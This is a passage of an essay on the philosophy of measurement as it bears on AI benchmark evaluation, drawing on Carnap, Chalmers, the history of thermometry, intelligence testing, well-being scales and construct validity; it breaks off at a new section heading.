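The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed a similar policy for logic in 1932. Intuitionist mathematicians accepted a proof that something exists only if it showed how to construct an example, while classical mathematicians also allowed indirect proofs. Carnap built a formal language suited to each approach and declined to call either correct, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tolerance, Metaphysics, and Meta-Ontology* explains. Under his *principle of tolerance*, people may build whatever logic they like, but anyone who wants to discuss it "must state his methods clearly".

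Carnap wanted people to judge even clearly stated languages by how well they worked in practice. He was tolerant about the choice of a language but not about the claims people made in it. A theory of a capability involves both. Using "reasoning" to mean reaching right answers to multi-step problems is a choice of language. That a single ability accounts for a system's success on all the items is a factual claim, and an evaluator can't make it true by stating it. Carnap's tolerance therefore applies to much of the conceptual theory but to little of the measurement model.

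The logician Kurt Gödel objected that a freely chosen framework might turn out to be inconsistent, and then every sentence would follow from it, including false ones about the world. He thought Carnap needed a proof of consistency, but by Gödel's own theorem, no framework with enough mathematics in it can prove its own consistency. The encyclopedia defends Carnap by arguing that a framework must be consistent to be useful, but its users don't have to prove this beforehand and can repair the framework if a contradiction turns up. The evaluator with the contradictory subtraction results can likewise repair the assumed theory by allowing for slips.

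Carnap also described how to replace a vague concept with a more exact one, which he called *explication*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, he wanted the new concept to be exact, similar enough to the old one to serve many of the same purposes, fruitful in further inquiry and, other things being equal, simple. One vague concept can have several good explications. For instance, scientists say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis when it makes the hypothesis probable (say, above 90%), but also when it only makes the hypothesis more probable than before. Evidence that raises a probability from 1% to 20% confirms the hypothesis only in the second sense. Confusing the two senses had helped produce an apparent proof that every statement confirms every other, and Carnap avoided that result by separating them.

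By these criteria, defining safety as refusal is exact and simple, but it drops most of what people mean by safety and would be little use in deciding what to deploy. The philosopher Peter Strawson objected to explication in general, arguing that replacing a concept changes the subject. Carnap replied that the original problem was often a product of vague language, so nothing real was lost. Each can be right about different benchmarks. A company that only needs correct invoices loses nothing when an evaluator replaces "reasoning" with "accuracy on invoices". But a regulator who asks whether a system can plan an attack on a power grid, and receives its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about electricity, can reasonably say that the evaluator changed the subject.

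### When definitions end a dispute

Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), gives a method for testing whether stating definitions will settle a disagreement. His first example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing in front of it, beside it and behind it. Distinguishing the two meanings settles the argument.

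Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed word and see whether the two sides can still state part of their original disagreement. For questions of the form "What is X?", he gives each side's definition its own label. The two laboratories that disagreed about "reasoning", for example, could write reasoning₁ for reaching right answers and reasoning₂ for following a valid procedure. Both can then say whether they expect a system's reasoning₁ on published problems to carry over to unfamiliar ones. If they disagree about this or any similar question, their dispute was at least partly about the system, and the definitions have helped them find what they need to test. If they agree on all such questions, the dispute was about a word.

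The method can also expose the jingle fallacy. If both laboratories say that a system reasons but mean different things by "reasons", they have reached what Chalmers calls *verbal agreement*. Benchmarks with familiar names probably produce a good deal of it.

In some disputes the word itself matters. If a supplier's contract promises a system that "reasons at the level of a junior accountant", the two sides can't settle a dispute by adopting two labels, because payment depends on what the contract means. Chalmers makes the same point about laws and about words such as "torture" that carry a moral judgement. Some concepts are also so basic that people can't state their disagreement without the word. If a language's only moral word were "good", two people could have a real moral dispute that they couldn't express without it. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in English, but tests of moral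 judgement may come close to one.

Cohnitz (2020) points out in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the proper response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. An evaluator who wrongly called a dispute about reasoning verbal would therefore treat a factual question as settled once the terms were defined.

If two people agree about everything except whether only reasoning₂ is really reasoning, Chalmers holds that they are disagreeing about how to use a word. Measurement realists may not accept this if they believe there is one real attribute for a test to detect. Chalmers suggests asking what role we want a concept to play. For example, we could replace "Which score measures reasoning?" with "Which score predicts whether a system's proofs will survive expert checking?" Different concepts may suit different roles, and Chalmers expects this to be normal for philosophical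 terms, which amounts to a permanent pluralism about them.

### Filling in an Evaluation Card

Jo and Wilson turn their advice into an Evaluation Card with four parts. In the first three, the evaluator states what a higher score should mean, whether the tasks have some structure such as a set of skills, and which sources of variation the evaluation averages over or holds fixed. In the fourth, the evaluator checks robustness by repeating the analysis under other plausible theories and trying to explain any differences. Jo and Wilson also advise evaluators, in a companion table, to consider which theories the available data can support.

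Here is a short card for the causal judgment task from BIG-Bench Hard, as Jo and Wilson ran it on seven small language models and scored it by averaging:

| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Meaning of capability | A higher score means that the model more often gives the yes-or-no answer that the test credits to a typical person, over 146 questions |
| Task structure | None; every question counts equally |
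| Systematic variation | Averaged over 20 rewordings of each question. Held fixed: the randomness setting, no extra reasoning, no long earlier conversation |
| Robustness checks | Across the tasks, item response theory gives mostly the same rankings. With the original wordings of this task, two pairs of models change places |

Surprisingly, the first entry tests whether a model can predict what people think. In Jo and Wilson's sample question, Brown needs a six, throws a die hoping for one, and gets it. The model has to say how a typical person would answer "Did Brown intentionally roll a six?" This question is about intention as much as causation, and a model that understands causes very well could do badly by ignoring popular opinion. Jo and Wilson summarize the task as deciding whether a statement is causal, which would give readers a quite different idea of the score.

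An evaluator could fill in the card without noticing any of this. For an evaluation that uses averages, Jo and Wilson suggest answering the first question with "average performance on a fixed item set", which is correct but would fit any benchmark. The card works better for stating the measurement model than for stating the conceptual theory.

### From the concept to the items

Wallach, Desai, Pangakis and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, concentrate on the part that the card neglects. They distinguish four levels: the background concept, the systematised concept, the measurement instruments and the individual measurements. In the causal judgment task, the background concept is whatever people mean by judging causes well. The instrument is the set of questions with its key and scoring script, and the measurements are the scored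 answers. Wallach and colleagues think that AI researchers tend to jump from the background concept to the instrument. Here the missing systematised concept would be an explicit definition, such as "agreement with most adults about who caused what, and whether they meant to".

Once the definition is written down, people can argue about it separately from the questions. A lawyer who knows nothing about language models could object that agreement with most adults is the wrong standard for a system that assesses liability. A psychologist could accept the standard but object that 146 questions don't cover it. Wallach and colleagues want people outside machine learning to take part in debates about the definition, but they don't present the framework as a cure-all.

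Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues later argued, in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, that evaluators must define the contexts of interest and the metrics as explicitly as the concept. For causal judgment, evaluators would have to say, among other things, which population the "typical person" belongs to. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) proposes a standard format, the *concept specification*, made of patterns with slots to fill. One pattern for causal judgment might be "a person brings about an outcome", with slots for whether the person intended it and whether it did any harm. A separate worksheet lists what a good specification should achieve.

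Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design, the framework that *ECBD* introduced, is the most demanding of these tools. It adapts a method from educational testing. Designers begin with the intended use: which systems they will test, who will use the results and how those people should interpret them. They then work through five modules:

- the capabilities that the benchmark should measure
- the pool of test items
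- the instructions or examples that each system receives
- the selection of items from the pool
- the scoring of responses and the way scores combine

In each module, designers have to disclose their choices by describing them, but they also have to justify those choices and support the justification with evidence. For causal judgment, a designer would have to explain how a question about intention reveals anything about causal judgment, and provide evidence that typical people give the answers in the key.

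The paper applies the framework to three well-known benchmarks and finds plenty of description, less justification and very little evidence. SuperGLUE, a benchmark of general language understanding, includes a causal reasoning task, but its designers neither define causal reasoning nor explain what it contributes to general language understanding. HELM reuses BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from real users, to measure social bias among other things, although the questions were not designed for that. The findings cover only three benchmarks and draw only on the papers that introduced them, so they leave out any evidence published elsewhere.

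None of this shows that the documentation helps readers understand scores. *ECBD* leaves user studies to future work and acknowledges that people may treat its worksheet as a checklist. Jo and Wilson's experiment tested language models, not readers. A simple, direct test would give two groups the same scores, give only one group the card, and ask both to predict how the systems will do on new tasks. The card might improve the predictions, or it might only make readers more confident, because a completed form looks rigorous regardless of its content.

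### Engineering and prediction

Many developers use benchmarks only to see quickly whether a change has helped. They want a number that is easy to compute and report, and they don't mind being vague about what it measures as long as it tracks performance in use or their own impression of the model. Jo and Wilson raise this objection themselves and accept that such benchmarks are legitimate. They reply that developers who use them still make assumptions about which differences matter and which are noise, and can state these assumptions without slowing their work.

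The reply isn't very convincing for a team choosing between two drafts of a model. The team claims nothing about mathematical ability, so the first step of the argument barely applies to it. *ECBD* concedes that thorough documentation and validation could also be expensive and slow, and might discourage people from designing benchmarks. But the objection covers only scores used inside the company. When the company publishes the same number as evidence that its new model reasons better, it makes a claim about a capability, and readers are entitled to know what that claim is.

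A different objection is that scores don't need a meaning if they predict what matters, such as failures after deployment, safety incidents or users' satisfaction. Jo and Wilson agree that real-world performance is the final test, but they argue that an explicit theory clarifies what a score is predicting. Somebody also has to decide which predictions count. In their example, a program screens for a disease that one person in a thousand has. If it declares everyone healthy, it is 99.9% accurate but misses every patient. We can tell that accuracy is a poor measure here because we know the program is meant to find those patients.

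If a test reliably predicted failures across many new systems, it would be reasonable to rely on it even if nobody could explain what it measured. But its predictions can fail when conditions change. Suppose scores on a reading test have predicted how well customer-service systems handle complaints, because both depend on careful reading. A new system whose training data included the test might score highly by recalling the answers, and the prediction would fail. People who knew why the prediction had worked would have a reason to check whether the training data included the test before relying on the score.

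### Assumptions nobody thought to state

No statement of assumptions is complete. Jo and Wilson's fuller equation for a score adds terms for the wording of the question, the system's settings and the surrounding context, then an ellipsis for everything else. They don't have a systematic list of such factors, and they call for one. *ECBD* states that its 20 questions aren't exhaustive. If a score were interpretable only when every assumption was written down, no score could be interpreted.

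Carnap's view of exactness suggests a more reasonable standard. He required an explication only to be more precise than the concept it replaced, and thought the right degree of precision depended on the purpose. Similarly, an evaluator can stop listing assumptions when the remaining ones couldn't change the result enough to affect the reader's decision. If two drafts of a model score 20 points apart, a factor that moves scores by 2 points doesn't need to be listed on the card.

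However, evaluators can apply this standard only to factors they know about. Rewording the questions shifted some of Jo and Wilson's accuracy figures a lot, but an evaluator who had never tried it would have left wording off the card in good faith, and readers would have had no reason to suspect an omission. Robustness checks catch some of these omissions. Publishing the items and every system's answers also helps, because other researchers can then test for factors the original evaluator never considered.

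## Have other sciences measured things before agreeing on a theory of them?

People used thermometers for roughly two centuries before physicists had the theory of temperature they accept today. Psychologists have given intelligence tests for more than a century and still define intelligence in different ways. Governments publish figures for well-being, while philosophers disagree about what it consists of. Of these three fields, only the study of heat has produced a theory that settled which readings were right.

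### Checking a thermometer without a thermometer

In the eighteenth century, even the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) retells this history from the philosopher Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Differences in air pressure explained only some of the variation. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the dissolved air, and the water then reached 112.2°C at normal pressure before it boiled explosively. Experimenters eventually got a steadier reading from the steam than from the water, provided they controlled the pressure and used a suitable vessel. They found this by trying different arrangements until the readings repeated, without needing to know what heat was.

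Thermometers that agree at two points can still disagree between them. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on Chang's book, reproduces a comparison of mercury, alcohol and water thermometers that all agreed at 0 and 100. When the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol thermometer read 44 and the water thermometer read 26.

Mercury is the right choice for a thermometer if it expands by the same amount for every degree. To check that, we would have to compare its volume with the temperature at many points, which requires a thermometer we already trust. If we used an alcohol thermometer, we would first have to know that alcohol expands evenly. This is the *coordination problem*: we can check a thermometer only with a law linking temperature to expansion, which we can check only with a thermometer. In *The Problem of Coordination*, a chapter of a 2008 book, the philosopher Bas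 van Fraassen argues more generally that we cannot answer what counts as measuring a quantity separately from what the quantity is. An evaluator who wants to test a law linking a language model's ability to its answers has the same problem, because the ability can be observed only through the answers.

The physicist Ernst Mach held that it makes no sense to ask which fluid expands evenly as it warms until people choose a standard fluid by convention. Operationalists go further and say that each type of thermometer defines its own quantity. In *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, Tal (2013) objects that nineteenth-century scientists chose air as the standard because of detailed experiments, not just for convenience.

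De Luc had already tried mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, reasoning that the mixture must be exactly halfway between them. On his scale, where water boiled at 80, that meant 40. According to NYU, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2. Mercury came closest of the liquids he tried, and De Luc concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers.

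De Luc's reasoning assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree it warms, which was disputed. Many of his contemporaries believed that heat was a substance, caloric, but they were divided into two schools. John Dalton, who followed the Irvinist school, noted that hot and cold water shrink when mixed. He thought that this reduced their capacity to hold caloric, so the mixture had to be hotter than De Luc had calculated. The chemical school, which followed Antoine Lavoisier, held that some caloric combines with matter and stops affecting its temperature, and René-Just Haüy used this to argue that the mixture had to be cooler. So even theorists who agreed that heat was a substance disagreed about the direction of De Luc's error. Pierre-Simon Laplace later derived from caloric theory that air thermometers gave the true temperature, but his derivation relied on assumptions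 about the forces between caloric particles that nobody could check.

(Caloric is easy to confuse with phlogiston, which belonged to the theory of burning that oxygen displaced, as *Modeling Changing Scientific Concepts with Complex Networks* (2026) recounts. Lavoisier rejected phlogiston but believed in caloric.)

### Regnault's test

In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault found a test for thermometers that needed no theory of heat. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, two thermometers of that type must at least agree in the same circumstances. He called this *comparability*.

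Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed with each other, because glass also expands when heated and different kinds expand differently. When an air thermometer showed 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of one kind of crystal read 360.5°C, and another made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Regnault found that air thermometers agreed more closely. He filled two of them with air at different densities, and up to about 340°C they never differed by more than 0.3 degrees.

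The test assumes what Chang calls the *principle of single value*: a real physical property can't have two values at once in the same situation. But it doesn't assume any law of expansion, so it avoids De Luc's difficulty. It also proves less than De Luc had hoped, because two air thermometers could agree perfectly and both be wrong. Regnault never showed that air expands evenly.

He was also partly lucky. When he compared an air thermometer with one containing a different gas (the notes call it sulfuric acid, probably meaning sulphur dioxide), they were nearly 3 degrees apart at around 320°C. He could not have used comparability to choose between the two gases if thermometers of the second kind had agreed among themselves as well as the air ones did, and he would have had no standard if every type had failed the test. NYU draws from Chang the point that relying on so few assumptions makes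 any verdict more secure, but may produce no verdict.

Regnault's apparatus included mercury thermometers, the type he had just discredited. He used them to correct for the air in the narrow connecting tubes. There was so little of this air that errors in the correction hardly affected the result, and the agreement of the final readings tested the whole arrangement.

### Progress by correction

Chang calls the general pattern *epistemic iteration*. Scientists start from an unproven standard, use it to build a better one, and then use that one to correct the first. People began with the feeling of hot and cold. They noticed that fluids swelled when things felt hotter, and built *thermoscopes*, devices that showed changes in temperature but had no numbers. They could then use thermoscopes to correct the feeling. For example, caves feel warmer in winter than in summer, but a thermoscope shows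 the opposite. Adding numbers let people compare readings from different devices, which exposed the disagreements that Regnault later studied.

The freezing point of mercury shows how this works when an instrument reaches its limit. To measure it with a mercury thermometer, Henry Cavendish had to assume that mercury contracts regularly until it freezes. Claude Pouillet later approached the same temperature with an air thermometer, an electrical thermometer made of bismuth and copper, and several alcohol thermometers. They all gave values near −40°C. Granados Mateo explains that none of these instruments had a secure foundation at that temperature, and that support for the measurement came from their agreement.

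The theory came last, when William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined an absolute scale of temperature from the theory of heat engines. He revised the scale after James Joule's work on energy. Joule and Thomson then did experiments that connected this abstract scale to real gas thermometers. Physicists could now say how far an air thermometer's reading was from the true temperature, a question that had made no clear sense to De Luc.

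Agreement between instruments is not always such strong evidence. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much a piece of clay shrank, and his conversion to ordinary degrees gave figures that were far too high. His critics had several other methods. According to NYU, Chang judges each of those methods to be as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and says their main strength was that they agreed with each other. They turned out to be more accurate, but nobody at the time could have shown this from any one of them.

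Chang concludes that progress in measurement can't mean getting closer to the truth, because nobody can compare a thermometer with temperature itself. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, accepts Chang's history but not this conclusion. He points out that methods with different assumptions often converge on the same value. Jean Perrin estimated Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, from the jittering of particles in a liquid. Robert Millikan obtained a similar value from the electric charge on oil drops, where jittering was only a source of error. Early estimates by different methods often agreed only to within a factor of ten or so, but by 2014 physicists knew the number to at least nine significant figures.

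Isaac argues that no convention could have produced that. Astronomers can decide whether Pluto is a planet by changing a definition, but nobody can change the gap between 354 and 360.5 that way. He therefore defends a limited measurement realism, in which the boiling point of water and the freezing point of oxygen are real fixed points a certain distance apart, even if our theory of temperature turns out to be wrong.

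Convergence is more convincing for Avogadro's number than for Regnault's thermometers, which had the same design and contained the same gas, and so could have had the same error. Pouillet's result is a better example. Chang and Isaac disagree about what convergence proves, but both treat a lack of it as a failure, so an evaluator can use it without settling their disagreement. Isaac also would not count a procedure that only ranks things as a measurement.

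### Intelligence tests

The French psychologist Alfred Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon published an intelligence test in 1905 to identify children who needed special teaching. By 1908 they were grouping the tasks by the age at which most children could do them. Binet did not think the test measured intelligence the way a ruler measures length.

Charles Spearman had proposed a theory in Britain a year earlier. He noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. At one preparatory school, the correlation between classics and French was 0.83, and even between classics and music it was 0.63. He explained this with a *general factor*, g, which contributes to every test, plus something specific to each.

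The theory makes a prediction that anyone can check. If four tests correlate with g at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and g is all they share, then the correlation between any two tests is the product of their correlations with g. The first and second tests correlate at 0.72 and the third and fourth at 0.42, and the product of those two correlations is 0.302. Pairing the first test with the third and the second with the fourth gives the same product, 0.63 × 0.48. Real correlations often came close to this pattern.

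Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the pattern Spearman found in test scores can appear without any general factor. He supposed that the mind has many small, independent abilities and that each test draws on a random selection of them. Tests correlate in this model because their selections overlap. Spearman's arithmetic could therefore show that one number summarises the scores well, but not that the scores have a single cause.

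Louis Thurstone, in *Primary Mental Abilities* (1938), gave more than fifty tests to 240 students and found about seven separate abilities, including verbal comprehension, number, memory and spatial ability. Many sets of factors reproduce the same correlations equally well, so to get these abilities he chose the set in which each test depends on as few factors as possible. He later allowed the abilities to correlate with each other, and a general factor could then account for those correlations. By then, he and Spearman disagreed less about the data than about which level of description mattered.

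Later psychologists combined the levels. Raymond Cattell divided general ability into *fluid* intelligence, used on unfamiliar problems, and *crystallized* intelligence, which comes from learning, and John Horn added further broad abilities. John Carroll, in *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), reanalysed more than 460 sets of test results and arranged the abilities in three layers, with dozens of narrow ones at the bottom, about eight broad ones in the middle and g at the top. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model merges these schemes. Many current test batteries follow it, and some AI researchers have borrowed it. But the model doesn't settle whether g is a real ability, which Carroll believed and Horn did not.

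When Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked two dozen experts to define intelligence for *What Is Intelligence?* (1986), they got about two dozen different answers. Contributors to a similar symposium in 1921 had also failed to agree. The definitions did overlap, since around half of the contributors each time mentioned higher-level thinking such as reasoning and problem solving. The 1986 group put more weight than the 1921 group on what a culture values and on how people monitor their own thinking.

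### What the predictions justified

Meanwhile, intelligence tests predicted school grades. *Intelligence: Knowns and Unknowns* (Neisser et al., 1996), a report for the American Psychological Association, put the correlation between test scores and grades at about 0.5. If both follow bell curves, about two-thirds of the children in the top half on the test are also in the top half for grades, compared with half by chance. Some of this correlation was built in, because designers of early tests judged them partly by whether the results matched children's progress at school.

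Frank Schmidt and John Hunter reported a correlation of 0.51 between intelligence test scores and job performance in an influential 1998 review. Paul Sackett and colleagues revised the figure to 0.31 in 2022, which lowers the two-thirds to about 60%. Employers see the work only of people they hired, so researchers have to estimate the correlation among all applicants, and Sackett's team thought that earlier estimates had corrected too much for this. Both sides could argue about the correction using only test scores, a measure of job performance and some statistics, without a definition of intelligence.

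That was enough to justify using a test to choose among applicants like those in the studies, or to find pupils who might need help, but not to justify claims about why people scored as they did. In *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923), the psychologist Carl Brigham analysed tests that the US Army had given during the First World War. Immigrants who had lived in the country longer scored higher. A simple explanation is that the tests rewarded familiarity with English and American life, but Brigham concluded that the more recent arrivals were innately less intelligent. He retracted this in 1930, after deciding that the tests could not support comparisons between national groups.

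Comparisons over time have a similar problem. James Flynn reported in 1987 that young Dutch men gained about 20 IQ points between 1952 and 1982 on a test of abstract patterns. By the standards of 1982, the average young man of 1952 would have had an IQ of about 80, near the level at which psychologists start to consider intellectual disability. Flynn found this absurd and concluded that the test measured something only loosely connected with intelligence. The test could still have predicted grades equally well in both years, so a correlation within each group doesn't show that the same score means the same thing in both.

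### Well-being

Philosophers have three main kinds of theory of well-being. Hedonists think a life goes well if it contains more pleasant experience than unpleasant. Desire theorists think it goes well if the person living it gets what they want. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

Each theory has scales that seem to suit it. Researchers sympathetic to hedonism ask people at intervals how they feel at that moment. The Satisfaction With Life Scale, on which people rate how far they agree with five statements such as "I am satisfied with my life", is closer to a desire theory. The United Nations' Human Development Index combines life expectancy, schooling and income, which looks like a short objective list. But the matches are loose. For example, a man who most wants a faithful wife,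 and wrongly believes he has one, may report high satisfaction although his desire is unfulfilled.

The scales can give different results for the same event. Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman asked patients to rate their pain every minute during a colonoscopy and then to judge the whole experience afterwards. The later judgements depended on the worst moment and the final few minutes, and hardly at all on how long the procedure lasted. A patient could go through more pain in total and remember it as less bad. In *Is there a single concept of well-being?*, Alexandrova uses this kind of conflict to argue that one camp was studying experience and the other people's judgements about their lives, and that they weren't really disagreeing about measurement. The open question was how either relates to well-being.

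Some statistical agencies have measured several aspects of well-being. Since 2011 the UK's Office for National Statistics has asked people to rate, from 0 to 10, how satisfied they are with life, how worthwhile the things they do are, and how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday. It reports the four answers separately, so it does not have to decide how much each should count towards overall well-being.

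Alexandrova first expected philosophers to supply a theory of well-being and scientists to supply the scales for measuring it. She gave this up because philosophers have no single theory, and the theories they have are too abstract to guide the choice of a questionnaire. For example, a researcher can't work out from hedonism which questions to ask patients with diabetes. Alexandrova instead wants *mid-level theories*, which describe well-being for a particular kind of person or purpose.

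Alexandrova's own example, in *What to expect when you are theorising well-being?*, is a theory of well-being for children. She proposes that children do well if they engage with the world in ways that suit a child, for example with curiosity and emotional security, and also develop the capacities they will need as adults. A child who was happy all day but learned nothing would do badly on the second condition, and a hedonist scale would not show this.

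Alexandrova also thinks that "well-being" can partly change its meaning between conversations. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her book, *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being*, describes the case of Masha, who is pregnant with her first child and has no secure job. A friend who asks how Masha is doing wants to know how the insecurity is affecting her mentally, while a social worker who asks the same question mainly wants to know whether she can support a baby.

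This last step is the most doubtful. The friend and the social worker may mean the same thing by well-being but be asking about different parts of it, or one kind of well-being may depend on different things in different circumstances. Alexandrova considers and rejects both explanations, but *Against Contextualism About Prudential Discourse* rejects her view that the meaning changes. Gavran Miloš (2026), in *Capabilitarian Well-Being and the Limits of Contextualism*, argues against her pluralism from the *capability approach*, which in this field means judging lives by what people are able to do and be. The case for mid-level theories doesn't depend on Alexandrova being right about this. Even if well-being is the same thing everywhere, a questionnaire for toddlers and one for retired miners need different items, and somebody has to justify them.

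The philosopher Jonathan Birch raised another difficulty in a comment on Alexandrova's article. Her theory of child well-being isn't neutral between the abstract theories, he argued, because a convinced hedonist won't mind if children behave in ways unsuited to children, provided it makes them happier. Alexandrova agreed that it sounds incoherent to combine hedonism as a general theory with a virtue-based theory for children, but she was reluctant to require coherence. She was tempted to treat the abstract theories as toolboxes of useful concepts. A hedonist would hardly accept this, since hedonism is a claim about what is good for everyone, including children.

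Tal doubts that well-being researchers could proceed as the thermometer makers did and let the theory come later, partly because deciding whether a questionnaire measures the right thing involves ethical judgements, which vary with the context. Cupples (2018), in *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing temperature with quality of life. She argues that repeated correction gave temperature a fixed meaning and definite values, but new situations keep raising new questions about what quality of life includes. It is hard to prove that these questions will never be settled. But Regnault's air thermometers revealed faults in mercury ones, while a better questionnaire for diabetes patients doesn't reveal faults in an economist's measure of national well-being.

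### How AI evaluation compares

A simple version of Regnault's test for AI would be to write a second benchmark to the same specification as the first and see whether systems get the same scores on both. When other researchers tried something like this with the school-mathematics benchmark GSM8K, models did significantly worse on the new questions. Jo and Wilson point out that the wording of a question, the system's settings and the earlier conversation can also change a score.

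A stable instrument is still possible. The boiling point of water also varied until experimenters controlled the vessel and the pressure, and evaluators can likewise fix the wording and the settings. But while a thermometer calibrated in steam can be used in other substances, a model's score under one fixed wording may not hold for users who phrase their questions differently. The principle of single value may even fail here, because a model that solves a problem in one phrasing and not in another may have no single level of ability on that problem, unless we define one as an average.

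AI scales also lack fixed points. When an evaluator sets zero at the average ability of the systems in a study, adding a system moves the zero. This is a bit like setting a thermometer's zero at the average temperature of whatever is in the laboratory. Rewording a test changes the rankings less than the scores, but rankings don't show how far apart the systems are, and Isaac's argument needs those distances.

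Independent checks exist for some capabilities. If a coding benchmark ranks one system above another, a company can give both systems real work and see whose programs run. Agreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence, because the same leaked questions or the same style of training can raise several scores at once. Developers also train their systems to do well on tests, a problem Regnault did not face when he worked with air. Flynn's findings on Dutch recruits suggest that an old benchmark may mislead when used to compare this year's models with those of three years ago, even if it predicts usefulness well within each year.

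*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) sets a stricter condition for claims about capabilities such as legal reasoning. Evaluators need a theory that explains what the capability is and how it relates to others, and they must test that theory rigorously before drawing conclusions from it. Regnault's work would not have met this condition, but it was still valuable. He claimed only that air thermometers agreed with each other and were the ones to use at high temperatures. An AI evaluator without a tested theory can make similarly limited claims, such as that two versions of a test agree or that a score predicts an outcome.

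Thermometry also started from cases that everyone could recognize. People who disagreed about caloric could still agree that steam was hotter than ice and that any thermometer showing otherwise was broken. Coding has a rough equivalent, since a program that crashes is bad under any theory. Reasoning has fewer such cases, because people who watch a model reach a right answer by an odd route may disagree about whether it reasoned at all. In moral judgement, nearly everyone would call some answers terrible, but on the questions people most want to test, the evaluators' own values help determine which answers count as good, much as they do for well-being.

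## Is there a right theory of a capability, and can evidence find it?

Measurement realists can object to Jo and Wilson's proposal on the ground that a test can't measure something that doesn't exist, however clearly its theory is stated. Joseph Priestley tested samples of gas for phlogiston. His theory was public and his readings were repeatable. They also predicted which gases would keep a candle burning brightly and a mouse alive for longer. But phlogiston doesn't exist, so he wasn't measuring it. Similarly, an evaluator may report a reasoning ability of 0.86 under theory T, and readers may understand exactly what this means, but if systems have no such ability, the number measures nothing or something else.

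### Existence and causation

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives the realist's two conditions for a valid test: the attribute exists, and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Priestley's test fails the first condition as a measure of phlogiston, because phlogiston doesn't exist. It meets both as a measure of oxygen, because the amount of free oxygen in a sample affected how far the water moved. The coding benchmark built from a tutorial site could fail the second condition even if coding ability exists, because its scores may reflect memory instead.

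This definition separates what makes a test valid from how anyone would find out whether it is valid. Priestley could have described his procedure more fully, or found more correlations between his readings and the health of mice, and the procedure still would not have been a valid test for phlogiston. Borsboom and colleagues emphasize existence and causes, whereas they say other theorists emphasize meaning and correlation.

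Realists still need a measurement model. Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh (2003), in *Validity and Truth*, call a test valid if and only if it is true that its scores measure the attribute, and they argue that this depends on what "measure" means. In classical test theory, the test itself defines the true score, so it can hardly fail to measure it. Latent variable theory, which includes item response theory, requires a hidden attribute behind the answers, and there may not be one. Realists can therefore agree with Jo and Wilson that evaluators should state their measurement model, but they would add that a clearly stated model can still be false.

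### A network of laws

Nobody can inspect a person's anxiety to see whether a questionnaire measures it. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued that we make clear what a construct is by stating the laws in which it occurs. They called the system of laws a *nomological network*. The laws connect constructs with each other and with things we can observe. They have to generate predictions about what people will do, and psychologists validate a test by checking those predictions.

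In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when an experimenter tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition. Further studies find a correlation of 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are, and of 0.55 with how much a painful electric shock disrupts the students' thinking. If the test measured ambition, we would expect scores to correlate with social class and career goals, but they have almost no correlation with either. Of the two theories, only anxiety can account for the whole pattern.

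Researchers can also use a network to estimate how much of the variation in a test's scores comes from the construct. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two tests have in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. This leaves at most 84% for creativity. If the scores also correlate at 0.60 with success on a laboratory problem that takes creativity, a tentative lower limit for creativity's share is 36%. The upper limit depends on the definition, so anyone who thinks that creativity includes knowledge can reject it.

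Cronbach and Meehl held that psychologists can't validate a test publicly unless its users accept substantially the same network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" only for open assault and another includes hidden hostility, evidence that convinces one that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the other that it doesn't. Test authors should therefore state their theory clearly enough for others to accept or reject it, which is close to what Jo and Wilson ask for seventy years later. But Cronbach and Meehl added that someone who rejects the theory can't accept the validation and has to validate the test again. Such a reader can interpret a theory-relative result, but the result gives them no reason to think the test measures what they mean by the word.

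True predictions don't prove that the construct exists, as Priestley's candles and mice show. Cronbach and Meehl accepted this. They thought scientists adopt a construct without ever demonstrating that it is correct, and that several ways of organizing a network may be equally defensible for a time. A realist would run the same experiments, since there is no other way to find out about hidden causes. The two views differ when incompatible networks fit the evidence equally well. Cronbach and Meehl let researchers work with any of them for now, while a realist holds that at least one is already wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

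Psychologists often use the term "construct validity", but Schimmack says in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify it using nomological networks, which specify how constructs relate to each other and to observable measures. As a result, he says, nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

### Intelligence as what the tests test

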